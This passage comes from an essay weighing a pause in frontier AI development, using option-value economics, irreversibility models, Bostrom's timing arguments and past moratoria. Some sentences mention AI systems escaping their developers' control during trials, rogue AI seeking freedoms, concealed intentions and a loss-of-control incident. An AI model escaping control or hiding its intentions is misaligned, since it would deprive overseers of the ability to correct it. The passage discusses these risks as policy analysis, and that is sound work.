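If p is instead either 0.20 or 0.31, the average is still 0.255, so proceeding immediately is still worth 74.5. After a pause, proceeding is worth 76 if p is 0.20 and about 65.6 if p is 0.31. Both are better than halting, so developers proceed either way, and the pause lowers the expected value without changing their decision.

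| What p might be | Proceed now | Pause that reveals p | Pause that reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.5 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 70.8 |
| 0.20 or 0.31 | 74.5 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

Spreading out p around the same average made no difference when the choice was final, but it can decide the matter when the choice can be delayed. Wide uncertainty favors a pause only if people would learn something during it and act on what they learned. Someone unsure whether p is 20 or 31 percent has a lot to worry about, but no reason to wait for a better estimate if they would make the same choice at either number.

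For waiting to help, the pause must reveal p, and a government or company must be willing to halt after bad news. If p is either 0.01 or 0.5, the combined chance of both must be about 60 percent before pausing beats proceeding. If each has a 75 percent chance, the combined chance is 56 percent, and proceeding is slightly better.

Research also seldom gives a certain answer. Suppose the pause produces a test that is equally accurate whichever case is true. If the test is right less than about 73 percent of the time, it has no value, because going ahead still looks better than halting even after a bad result. A more accurate test could change the decision, but it has to be right about 89 percent of the time before waiting for it is better than going ahead without it.

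The equal odds are an assumption too. A pause that reveals p wins if the dangerous case has more than about a one in three chance of being true, and loses otherwise. Our ignorance about p hasn't gone away; it has moved into the odds. The value of the halt matters as well. If it is below about 55, bad news is hardly worth having, because the only alternative is nearly as bad as the gamble. If it is above about 94, developers should halt at once and not bother to find out. The argument for waiting is made for people who think a world without advanced AI would be a real loss but a bearable one. (It also assumes that they can end the pause when the news is good, and a pause has sunk costs of its own.)

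### When the prospect of learning argues against restraint

The expectation that we will learn more about AI leads some people to call for a pause, but opponents of a pause can appeal to it too. They can argue that if we will understand AI much better in two years, we should wait to restrict it, because we are bound to get the rules wrong now. Economists call this "learn then act".

Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied choices where development is all-or-nothing or its benefits rise linearly with its amount. Many choices about AI are matters of degree, such as how widely to deploy it in hospitals or how many agents to run without supervision. For these, expecting to learn more later can favor doing either less or more now.

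Suppose a family's well may contain something harmful, and the harm depends on the total amount they drink. They will get laboratory results next year. They might cut down now, in case they learn that they have already drunk too much, or they might drink as usual, because the results will come in time for them to stop. If no results were coming, they would have to choose a cautious amount and stick to it.

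In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition for whether the prospect of better information should make a person do more or less of something today. Let J(x, π) be the value of the best future she can arrange if she does an amount x today and will then hold beliefs π. The slope of J with respect to x is how much a little more activity today adds to that value or takes away from it. Better information spreads out her possible later beliefs, because she ends up surer one way or the other. If the slope is concave in π, it is lower on average across these more extreme beliefs than at the belief in the middle, so she should do less today. If it is convex, she should do more.

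*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a product that may turn out to be toxic. People use some of it now and some later, the damage depends on the total used, and scientists report in between. In this model, expecting better science is a reason to use less today only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion.

Both terms describe the curve v(x), the value that people get from an amount of consumption x. Absolute risk aversion is

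A = −v″/v′,

which measures how much someone would pay to avoid a small gamble. Absolute prudence is

P = −v‴/v″,

which measures how much more she saves when her future income becomes less certain. These are different traits. It is possible to hate gambling and still not put aside an extra penny because a gamble is coming.

The condition is P > 2A because information has two opposite effects on how much of the product people use today. It makes the future better on average, since people can adjust to what they learn, so they worry less and use more today. The strength of this effect depends on A. But information also makes future use more variable, because it will depend on what people learn. A prudent person prepares for that by using less today, and the strength of this effect depends on P.

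For the most common family of curves, v(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. This γ is Weitzman's η, and at the usual value of about 2, a society should use more of a suspect product today if scientists are studying it than if they aren't. When γ is exactly 1, expected learning makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues suspect that this is why learning hardly matters in several well-known climate models, which use that value. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so we can't tell from the evidence whether it is above or below 1.

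Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. In a simulation by Gollier and colleagues with γ = 0.5, the best amount of the product to use today falls from 10 units to 4 when the scientists' report improves from useless to good enough to make people 70 percent sure of the answer. It falls below 2 if people also can't clean up the product faster than it decays naturally. With γ = 2 and the same limit on cleanup, better science sometimes lowers the best amount to use today and sometimes raises it.

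Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so people may have reason to keep their options open even when it fails. They regard the real exceptions as special cases that probably don't matter much in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the case for flexibility holds whenever information is worth more to people who have more room to use it. The simulation with γ = 2 partly supports the objection, since better science did sometimes justify restraint there. But that result doesn't establish the general rule people assume when they say we should slow down because we will soon know more.

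How much of this applies to AI depends on how the harm would arise. If harm builds up with use, as it might with disinformation or dependence on AI advice, then AI resembles the suspect product, and the prospect of learning more doesn't clearly favor pausing or proceeding. If the danger comes from a single training run that can't be undone, the choice is more like the one about the land.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

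*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of getting information about a technology. Learning by waiting happens as time passes, without further development, but it delays the technology's benefits. Learning by doing requires developing or deploying the technology further, so people may scale up something dangerous and be unable to reverse it. Economists who have modeled AI regulation reach opposite recommendations largely because they make different assumptions about how this learning happens.

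In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a new technology's risks by waiting. In their model, the technology can spread through every sector of the economy and make output grow faster, but there is a 20 percent chance that it eventually leads to a "disaster", meaning harms like disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster comes, about half of the sectors already using the technology can't switch back. The date of the disaster is random, 20 years away on average, and doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

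Acemoglu and Lensman recommend adopting a new technology slowly at first and faster later. In their model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. The more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they pay for only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax the use of the technology, at different rates in different sectors, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

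The 40-to-60-year figure depends on the assumption that harms would become apparent even if hardly anyone used the technology. This is reasonable for some harms, since researchers can find out that a model writes convincing propaganda without giving it to a billion people. It isn't reasonable for harms that appear only with use. For example, people wouldn't have learned whether airplanes crash by going forty years without flying them. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that people may learn something from early adoption, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

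Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, wider adoption makes people more likely to discover it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. Let m be the chance that it is harmful, and weight the two periods equally. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if m is below 25 percent. Now suppose full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. That period is still worth 1 − 4m, but people keep AI in the second period only if it proved harmless, which adds 1 − m. The total is 2 − 5m, so adoption is worthwhile if m is below 40 percent. Even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may therefore want to adopt it for a while to find out.

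This assumes that she can reverse her decision. If adoption is permanent, optimists and pessimists behave more alike under the same numbers. A planner who puts m at 20 percent would have adopted AI everywhere at once but should now begin with about two thirds of the economy. A planner who puts it at 27 percent would have refused AI but should now begin with about 45 percent of the economy.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes from Gans's work that people who want a pause need to show that somebody would learn about the harms during it, and that otherwise we should push forward unless we are extremely worried. This is right about pauses whose only purpose is to learn. But a pause can also make AI safer without teaching anyone what p is, and r measures this effect in the running example. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise note that waiting gives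 people time to reduce harms as well as to understand them.

A bigger problem with applying the result to catastrophe is that Gans's planner survives the harm and can respond to it. Nobody could respond to extinction or, by definition, reverse a permanent loss of control. Learning by doing protects against catastrophe only if smaller failures come first, resemble it enough to be recognized as warnings, and leave time to stop. The Hugging Face incident, which helped to change Amodei's mind about speed, was a smaller failure of this kind. There may be routes to catastrophe without such a warning, and people could not find one through learning by doing until the catastrophe had happened.

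In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) look for a policy between pausing and proceeding. They first proposed making developers test their algorithms and pay for any harm to outsiders, which came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, they prefer a two-step procedure in which a regulator either allows a release or requires a trial on a limited number of users, and then uses the results to approve the algorithm or withdraw it. They moved away from taxes and liability because developers tend to be more optimistic than everyone else. The prospect of paying for harm won't deter a company that thinks its product is harmless, and a regulator can't adjust a tax to beliefs it can't observe.

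They offer Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as believing that the only appropriate way to deal with the risks is to "ship product and learn". Their model supports a limited version of this approach, in which the company releases the product to a few people first and can withdraw it. If release is irreversible and the expected harm exceeds the benefit, the best number of trial users in their model is zero.

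Koh and Sanguanmoo count these trials as learning by doing, while Gans thinks they are closer to laboratory work, because a small enough trial exposes hardly anyone. The disagreement matters because small trials reveal some harms better than others. A trial with a thousand people may be nearly as informative as one with a billion if the product's harms show up user by user, but it reveals very little about harms that come from everybody using AI at once, such as a change in how elections work. And a model that could escape its developers' control might do so during the trial.

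We can add learning by doing to the running example. Let p again be 0.01 or 0.5 with equal odds, and suppose developers can find out which by building one more generation of models, which carries a tenth of the total danger. If p is 0.01, they continue and get 99. If p is 0.5, they face a 5 percent chance of catastrophe while finding out and halt if they avoid it, for an average of 57. The plan is therefore worth 78, one point more than the pause that reveals p. If the next generation carries more than about a sixth of the danger, the pause is better. If it carries more than a third, finding out p doesn't help, because so much of the risk has already passed that developers would do better to finish than to halt.

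So people who agree on p, on the value of a halt and on how much there is to learn can still disagree about whether to pause. One may think the next generation of models is a low-risk experiment, while another thinks it carries a large part of the total risk. Who is right depends on the particular models and can change from one year to the next.

### Does alignment research need stronger models?

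The economic models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Guerreiro and colleagues concern the adoption or release of AI, whereas a pause restricts the development of more capable systems. This difference somewhat favors pausing, because companies can still deploy existing AI models while training is on hold, and people can keep discovering how those models fail. They lose the information that can be learned only from a stronger model.

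Some people think safety knowledge comes mainly from working with real systems, so a pause would halt progress on safety as well as capabilities. In her 2023 essay against a pause, Belrose argued that alignment research advances through feedback from such systems, so limiting researchers to models like GPT-4 would hold it back.

Amodei's low opinion of the 2023 models as research material supports the argument against pausing that year, but his view of current models gives less support to the argument against pausing today. If they are the "gold mine" he describes, researchers can keep learning from them for some time without new ones. Companies also have internal models that are stronger than anything outsiders can use, so a pause could give most researchers more capable systems to study, provided that the companies grant them access. The argument that research needs stronger models will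 apply again once researchers have learned most of what they can from the current ones. Nobody knows when that will be, but it doesn't look close.

### Is understanding keeping up?

If safety knowledge grew as fast as capability, there would be little reason to wait for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, doubts that any lab can keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer with current alignment and monitoring, which suggests that safety knowledge is growing more slowly than capability. AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap, unless it helps safety research just as much. But Pachocki's view is one insider's judgment, and, as Gan points out, nobody knows how productive safety research is. We therefore can't be sure that the gap is growing, or calculate how fast.

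Even if understanding is falling behind, a pause would not necessarily close the gap. Suppose that researchers answer 50 questions about AI safety a year while development continues, and that each year's new models raise 80 more. During a pause they answer only 30 a year, because they have less to work with, but no new models raise further questions. They learn faster if development continues, but the backlog grows by 30 questions a year, whereas during a pause it shrinks by 30. Belrose could therefore be right that development speeds up alignment research and still be wrong about which policy leaves us less ignorant. On the other hand, some of the most important questions are about models that nobody has built, and a pause would only postpone those.

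The calculation also depends on how long it takes to learn p. If p is either 0.01 or 0.5, a pause that is certain to reveal it is better than proceeding as long as the delay loses less than about 10 points. If the loss grows steadily with time, researchers have about twice as long as the original 5-point pause to find the answer. If the year or two that Amodei wants to gain would lose 5 points, they have between two and four years.

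## What cannot be undone, on either side

The landowner in the last section could always develop her land later, so only development was permanent. In policy, it is rare for only one option to have permanent effects. If a government makes power stations install expensive filters and the smoke turns out to be harmless, nobody gets the money back. A pause in AI development could also have permanent effects, so a rule against doing what we can't undo may count against pausing as well as proceeding.

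*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Permanent damage makes early action more valuable than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis shows. But if a policy has costs that can't be recovered, society has a reason to wait and find out whether it needs the policy.

### Waiting to regulate

In Pindyck's example, factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. The pollutant builds up in the environment, and about 2 percent of the stock breaks down each year. Each ton in the stock currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will learn whether the annual damage from then on will be $10 or $30 a ton, with each equally likely. A policy that permanently ends the emissions has a sunk cost of $2 billion. The discount rate is 4 percent, so a dollar ten years from now is worth about 67 cents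 today.

Ending the emissions today would prevent an average of $2.5 billion in damage, so a conventional analysis recommends it. But that analysis compares acting today only with never acting. Society could instead wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30 a ton. (At $10 the policy would prevent less damage than it costs. The break-even point is $16.)

By acting today, society gives up $1.330 billion. It pays the full $2 billion now, when it could have had an even chance of paying it in ten years and an even chance of never paying it. If K is the cost of the policy, i the discount rate and T the length of the wait, the amount is

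K(1 − ½e^(−iT)).

Acting today gains $1.243 billion. Of this, $0.824 billion comes from avoiding the damage from another ten years of emissions. The other $0.419 billion comes from avoiding the damage from later emissions, which a society that had waited would allow if the damage was only $10 a ton. Society should wait, because acting today gives up more than it gains, though only by $87 million.

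| Version of the example | Given up by acting now | Gained by acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Pollutant breaks down half as fast | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |
| Both changes | $1.330 billion | $0.989 billion | Wait |
| Society can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act now |

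Longer-lasting damage favors acting now, as most people would expect. But in the third row, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, even though the average damage is still $20 a ton and the worst case is worse than before.

Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the damage turns out to be high, a society that waited will adopt the policy too, and will then do the same as one that acted at the start. The two differ after the tenth year only if the damage turns out to be low, because then the society that acted early has wasted its money. That waste is bigger the lower the damage might turn out to be. Making the worst case worse makes no difference as long as the average stays the same.

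Under some conditions, this is a strong argument for proceeding with AI. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, and a pause halves the danger that remains when it begins. Pausing now is worth 82.9 points on average. If developers could learn p without taking any risk, and then pause only if it was 0.5, they would average 85.1 points. All of the gain comes from avoiding a needless pause when p is 0.01.

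But in Pindyck's model, as in Gans's, survival until the news arrives is certain, so the principle is a poor guide to extinction. If developers have to take on more than about 19 percent of the total danger to learn p, pausing now is better.

The last row of the table covers how reversible the policy itself is. If society can cancel the policy after good news and recover most of what it spent, it loses little by acting early. Acting now is better if society can recover more than about 75 percent of that spending. A pause that developers can end quickly and cheaply is therefore easier to justify than one that breaks up research teams and bankrupts chip factories.

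Pindyck adds that companies expecting the government to reverse a policy will put off adjusting to it, much as Aschenbrenner expected AI developers to spend a short pause preparing their next training run.

In another version of the example, society can choose how far to cut emissions, and each ton costs more to eliminate than the one before. Waiting is better if the first ton costs $4,000, but society should make a partial cut immediately if it costs $1,000. By the same reasoning, a mild slowdown might be worthwhile now even if a full pause isn't, provided that the first few months of delay do much less harm than later ones.

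When Pindyck lets information arrive continuously, the benefits needed to justify acting rise. With his central numbers, the policy's benefits must be more than twice its cost before society should adopt it, even though the pollution in that version of the model never breaks down. Irreversible damage is therefore not an automatic reason to hurry.

### Which irreversibility matters more

Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) studied the same tension in climate policy. A country might emit less today in case warming proves permanent and severe, or invest less in clean equipment in case the equipment proves unnecessary. Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (2009) explains that Kolstad's theory gives no general answer. The result depends on factors such as how quickly greenhouse gases leave the atmosphere and how quickly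 the equipment wears out.

Kolstad then simulated this in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*. Only the sunk investment mattered in the simulation, which was a reason for weaker controls at first. He also found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it leaves people freer to adjust. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, interpret the simulation as suggesting that we should worry only about irreversible investment.

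That conclusion depends on what Kolstad meant by irreversible damage. In his model, damage is irreversible because emissions cannot go below zero. This limit matters only if people get such bad news that they would want to pull gas back out of the air. In the simulation they never wanted to, so the limit had no effect.

With AI, people might well run into this kind of limit. If a company released a model that turned out to help terrorists make weapons, the government would want to undo the release and couldn't. So Kolstad's result doesn't show that sunk costs are the main concern with AI.

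*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999) comes closer to the AI case. In its model, a catastrophe can reduce everyone's welfare to zero forever, and it becomes more likely as greenhouse gases accumulate. Narain and Fisher find that the permanence of the gases affects policy more than the permanence of the investment does, roughly the reverse of what Kolstad found. But nobody in the model learns anything in time to act on it, so the model leaves out the main reason for waiting. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) said of an earlier version that this sort of catastrophe does little more than make people discount the future more heavily.

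In Pommeret and Prieur's model, when the policy is cheap, a society that takes both irreversibilities into account pollutes more than it would if everything were reversible, because it expects to adopt the policy later. It pollutes less when the policy is expensive.

So four studies of the same problem give different answers, mainly because they define "irreversible" differently and assume different costs. Climate economists at least know roughly how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. We have no comparable figure for AI, so we have to look at the possible losses one at a time.

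### What proceeding could make permanent

Extinction is the only loss that leaves nobody to correct the mistake. For the same reason, nobody can have direct evidence about how likely it is. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes a long pause, complained in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behaved. He had a point in 2023, when the best public model mostly did what people asked, but his criticism has been weaker since the Hugging Face incident.

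Losing control of AI might be permanent even if it doesn't kill everyone. Barnett follows the economist Robin Hanson in thinking that rogue AI systems would mainly seek freedoms such as the right to own property and choose their work. If so, people might bargain with them as weaker groups have bargained with stronger ones. But bargaining wouldn't return control to us, and weaker groups have often done badly out of it. Smaller failures are reversible as long as people can still switch the systems off. There is evidence that such failures happen, but none that shows how they would develop in a much more capable system.

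Someone could also use AI to gain power and keep it. Dictatorships have ended when rulers died, armies changed sides or foreign enemies won. AI might weaken some of these checks by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. This is plausible, but nobody has seen it produce a permanent regime. Even ordinary dictatorships have lasting effects. Barnett notes that people in eastern Germany still vote differently from those in the west, more than thirty years after reunification. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a pause would reduce this danger just because it reduced the danger of misaligned AI. A pause could give people time to build checks on AI-assisted power, or it could give that power to whoever enforced the pause.

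Released weights are a more ordinary example. A model's weights are the numbers that developers set by training it, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without permission. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, someone posted the weights online within about a week, and Meta could not get them back. There is good evidence, then, that a release is irreversible. The harm may not be permanent, though, because a dangerous model becomes less of a threat if defenses improve faster than people's ability to misuse it.

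It can also become more of a threat. In *We’re Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models without training new ones. A stolen model that seems harmless might therefore become dangerous later. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

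### Would the same reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

Barnett objects that all actions are irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are especially hard to undo. If that were enough reason to delay them, he argues, it would also have justified delaying the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. He thinks those delays would have been a mistake.

Delay can also cause harm that can't be undone, which is a convincing reply to the slogan "don't do what you can't undo". Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five. Delaying the steam engine for a few decades so that philosophers could consider it would have been a disaster for many families.

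It is less convincing as a reply to the argument from option value, which requires that people learn something useful during the delay. People in 1780 could have learned very little by waiting. They had no climate science, and much of what they later learned about factories came from having them. Change was also slow and local enough for people to react. Parliament could see what the mills were doing to children, and it eventually passed laws against it. And nobody had good reason to think that a cotton mill might kill everyone, so anyone applying the running example in 1780 would have put p far below 0.05 and proceeded.

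Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was, and caution could have been sensible even though things went well. But neither point shows that caution was sensible in 1780. A better reply to Barnett is that the same questions have different answers for AI. Researchers can learn from today's models while they wait, and a single training run might have effects that nobody can reverse.

Barnett's comparison is a good one for people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. It shouldn't persuade someone who expects AI to improve itself within a few years.

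### What a pause could make permanent

Deaths during a pause are permanent, so for the people who die, the delay is as final as extinction. The 5 points already include these deaths, though the number that AI would have prevented is a forecast.

A lost lead is easier to recover from. Google seemed to have fallen behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but it is now back among the leaders. The loss could become permanent if whoever was ahead at the crucial time used AI to gain lasting military or economic dominance, which Carlsmith thinks we can't rule out. He accepts that a pause could in principle preserve everyone's relative position, but doubts that it would in practice.

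A pause might also create an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power and ideas that developers put to use all at once when the pause ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year pause, each chip could do as much at the end as eight could at the start. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the multiple could be from about 3 to 28. Any chips that companies bought during the pause would add to the overhang.

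Carlsmith expects people to find fewer improvements if they can't test them on large models, so these figures are probably too high. Developers might also only catch up to where they would have been without a pause, rather than get ahead. But people worry about the speed, because five years of progress in one year gives everyone less time to notice problems at each step.

Suppose research during a pause halves the danger, but the rush afterward raises the remaining danger by 50 percent. Then r is 0.75, and pausing is better only if p is above about 0.17. If the rush doubles the remaining danger, r is 1 and the pause does not reduce the danger. Nobody has measured the effect of such a rush, since nobody has paused frontier AI development. A government could largely prevent it by limiting chip purchases during the pause or letting developers restart in stages.

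Karnofsky worries most about a partial pause that stops large training runs but leaves companies free to buy hardware and improve their algorithms, because progress after it ended might be faster than if nobody had paused. He said he would have the world pause if it were up to him, but he thought it would be bad to have a pause that rested on executive orders, was enforced patchily, and had a good chance of being cancelled by the next president. People might then conclude that its supporters had raised a false alarm. A pause can therefore be too easy to reverse. Pindyck's society benefits from being able to cancel its policy after good news, but a new president might cancel a pause without any news.

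The pause also needs somebody to enforce it. Carlsmith is not very worried about enforcement within one country, where an AI regulator could work like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether planes are safe without building any. Enforcement between countries is harder because the United States and China have no neutral body they would both trust with their most valuable secrets. One country or a single joint project might end up controlling both the rules and the technology. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

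Barnett argues that the powers needed to enforce a pause would grow with time. In 2023 he thought it would eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which then cost around $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, prices might return to their earlier level in a decade. After that, enforcers would have to watch ordinary computers and stop people from sharing research. He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

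The risk of totalitarianism is a serious argument against a fifty-year pause, but a weak one against a two-year pause. One commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett's own point that governments can't even get rid of tax havens partly supports this, since it suggests that they would fail to enforce a global ban rather than build a world government to save it. Barnett answers that about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies, so we shouldn't treat totalitarianism as exotic. That shows it can happen in a country, but it is much weaker evidence that every country would submit to it to stop AI.

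A pause might also never end. Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, delaying its spread by more than ten years. Governments could ban it openly, keep extending a temporary pause, or regulate so strictly that nobody can comply. He thinks extension is the natural course, because developers may be unable for decades to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. The overhang makes this worse, because ending a pause becomes more frightening the longer it lasts.

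In the running example, a permanent halt is worth 60. If p is 0.255 and a pause would otherwise halve the danger, pausing is still better as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 37 percent. If p is 0.15, the limit is only about 10 percent. We can't compare Barnett's range directly with these limits, because the range covers restrictions that eventually end and ones that don't begin as a pause. But the range is high enough to matter to someone only moderately worried about AI.

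### Do pauses end?

Earlier moratoria don't divide as neatly as Barnett suggests. He lists three that governments or scientists soon lifted and three that turned into lasting bans.

| What people paused | When it began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA research | July 1974 | Work resumed under safety principles after February 1975 |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | The government lifted the pause in December 2017 |
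| Human reproductive cloning | 1997, after Dolly the sheep | Many countries adopted bans, which remain in force |
| Germany's older nuclear reactors | March 2011, for three months | Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 |
| Nuclear weapons tests | 1958 | Testing resumed in 1961; a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963 |

People recommend the recombinant DNA pause as a model more often than any other. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The participants met at Asilomar, California, about seven months later and worked out how to continue safely.

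Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes what followed. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on the Asilomar principles in June 1976 and relaxed them over the years as the feared dangers did not appear. It could easily have gone differently. On the day the rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban on the work, which would have covered Harvard and MIT. The city settled for a moratorium of several months and then allowed the work under its own rules.

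Gain-of-function research gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. The US government paused funding for some of it, on influenza, SARS and MERS, and resumed three years later with a special review for the riskiest proposals. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 the White House ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous work of this kind.

Barnett counts the original pause among the quickly lifted ones, but three years is not quick for AI. If a year or two of delay loses 5 points, as the last section supposed, three years lose between 7.5 and 15. A three-year pause that halves the danger is then worthwhile only if p is above a threshold between 14 and 26 percent, instead of 9.5 percent.

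Human cloning is the clearest case of a pause that lasted. President Clinton barred federal funding for it in March 1997 and asked private researchers to stop voluntarily. His bioethics commission recommended a law that would expire after a few years so that Congress could reconsider. Congress couldn't agree on a law, but many other countries passed bans and have kept them. Safety was one reason, but many people also thought cloning humans was wrong, and better safety data wouldn't have changed their minds. The bans also cost hardly anyone money. AI is different in this respect, since a great many companies and customers would want it back.

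Nuclear power also had customers, but they weren't enough to keep Germany's reactors open. After the Fukushima accident, the government shut its older reactors for three months, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all the country's reactors. Barnett uses this as an example, but it is weaker support than it looks, because Germany had already decided to phase out nuclear power about a decade earlier and had postponed the closures only months before the accident. The pause helped restore an old policy that many Germans still wanted. Japan, where the accident happened, also shut down its reactors, but it began restarting them in 2015 and has since brought back more than a dozen.

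The United States never formally paused nuclear power, but its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Barnett blames regulators. They are part of the reason, but so are cheap natural gas and badly managed construction projects. Still, the case is a useful warning that a technology can stall for decades while remaining legal.

The 1958 pause in nuclear testing collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed. Barnett also counts this pause as one that turned into a permanent ban, but the 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. This is evidence that pauses can fail to last even when the weapons involved could kill hundreds of millions of people.

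We can't use these cases to estimate how often pauses become permanent, because they were chosen for being memorable. But they cast doubt on the idea that an end date is enough to keep a pause temporary. Germany's pause had an end date and led to a permanent shutdown. The recombinant DNA pause had no fixed end date, but the scientists who started it wanted to return to work and had arranged a meeting to decide how.

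## Expected-value models of when to build

Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate the best time to end a pause by putting a number on each unknown and finding the option with the highest expected value. Their answers differ widely. In one model, building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) raises life expectancy even if it has a 96 percent chance of killing everyone, while in another, a 0.3 percent chance is too high to justify building it.

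### If future generations count fully

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for hurrying. The stars are burning energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people living good lives. By Bostrom's most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore want faster progress.

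Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should want safety much more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total, the same expected loss as a 1 percent chance of extinction. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

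On this view, a five-year pause would lose about five billionths of the value of success, compared with 5 percent in the running example. If the pause halves the danger, it is worthwhile whenever p is above about one in a hundred million.

Concern about existential risk favors a pause only if the pause makes us safer overall. Bostrom counts anything that permanently ruins humanity's prospects as an existential risk, and a permanent pause could do that.

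The argument also depends on counting distant lives about as much as present ones. Bostrom thinks it holds under some discounting, but ordinary discount rates greatly shorten the delay it justifies. If we value everything 1 percent less for each year we wait for it, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of only about a year.

### If only people alive now count

Someone who cares only about people who already exist can't accept a delay of even a hundred years. Bostrom noted in 2003 that such a person would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantifies this tradeoff.

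The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure aging, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy as long as

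(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, while other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. He prefers the surgery comparison because a patient who refuses the operation still has the disease, just as about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that AI would cure aging. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop aging, and the running example assumed no such benefit. With Bostrom's lifespans, a permanent halt would be worth about 3 points instead of the 60 in that example, and hardly any bad news about AI could justify stopping for good.

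### How long to wait

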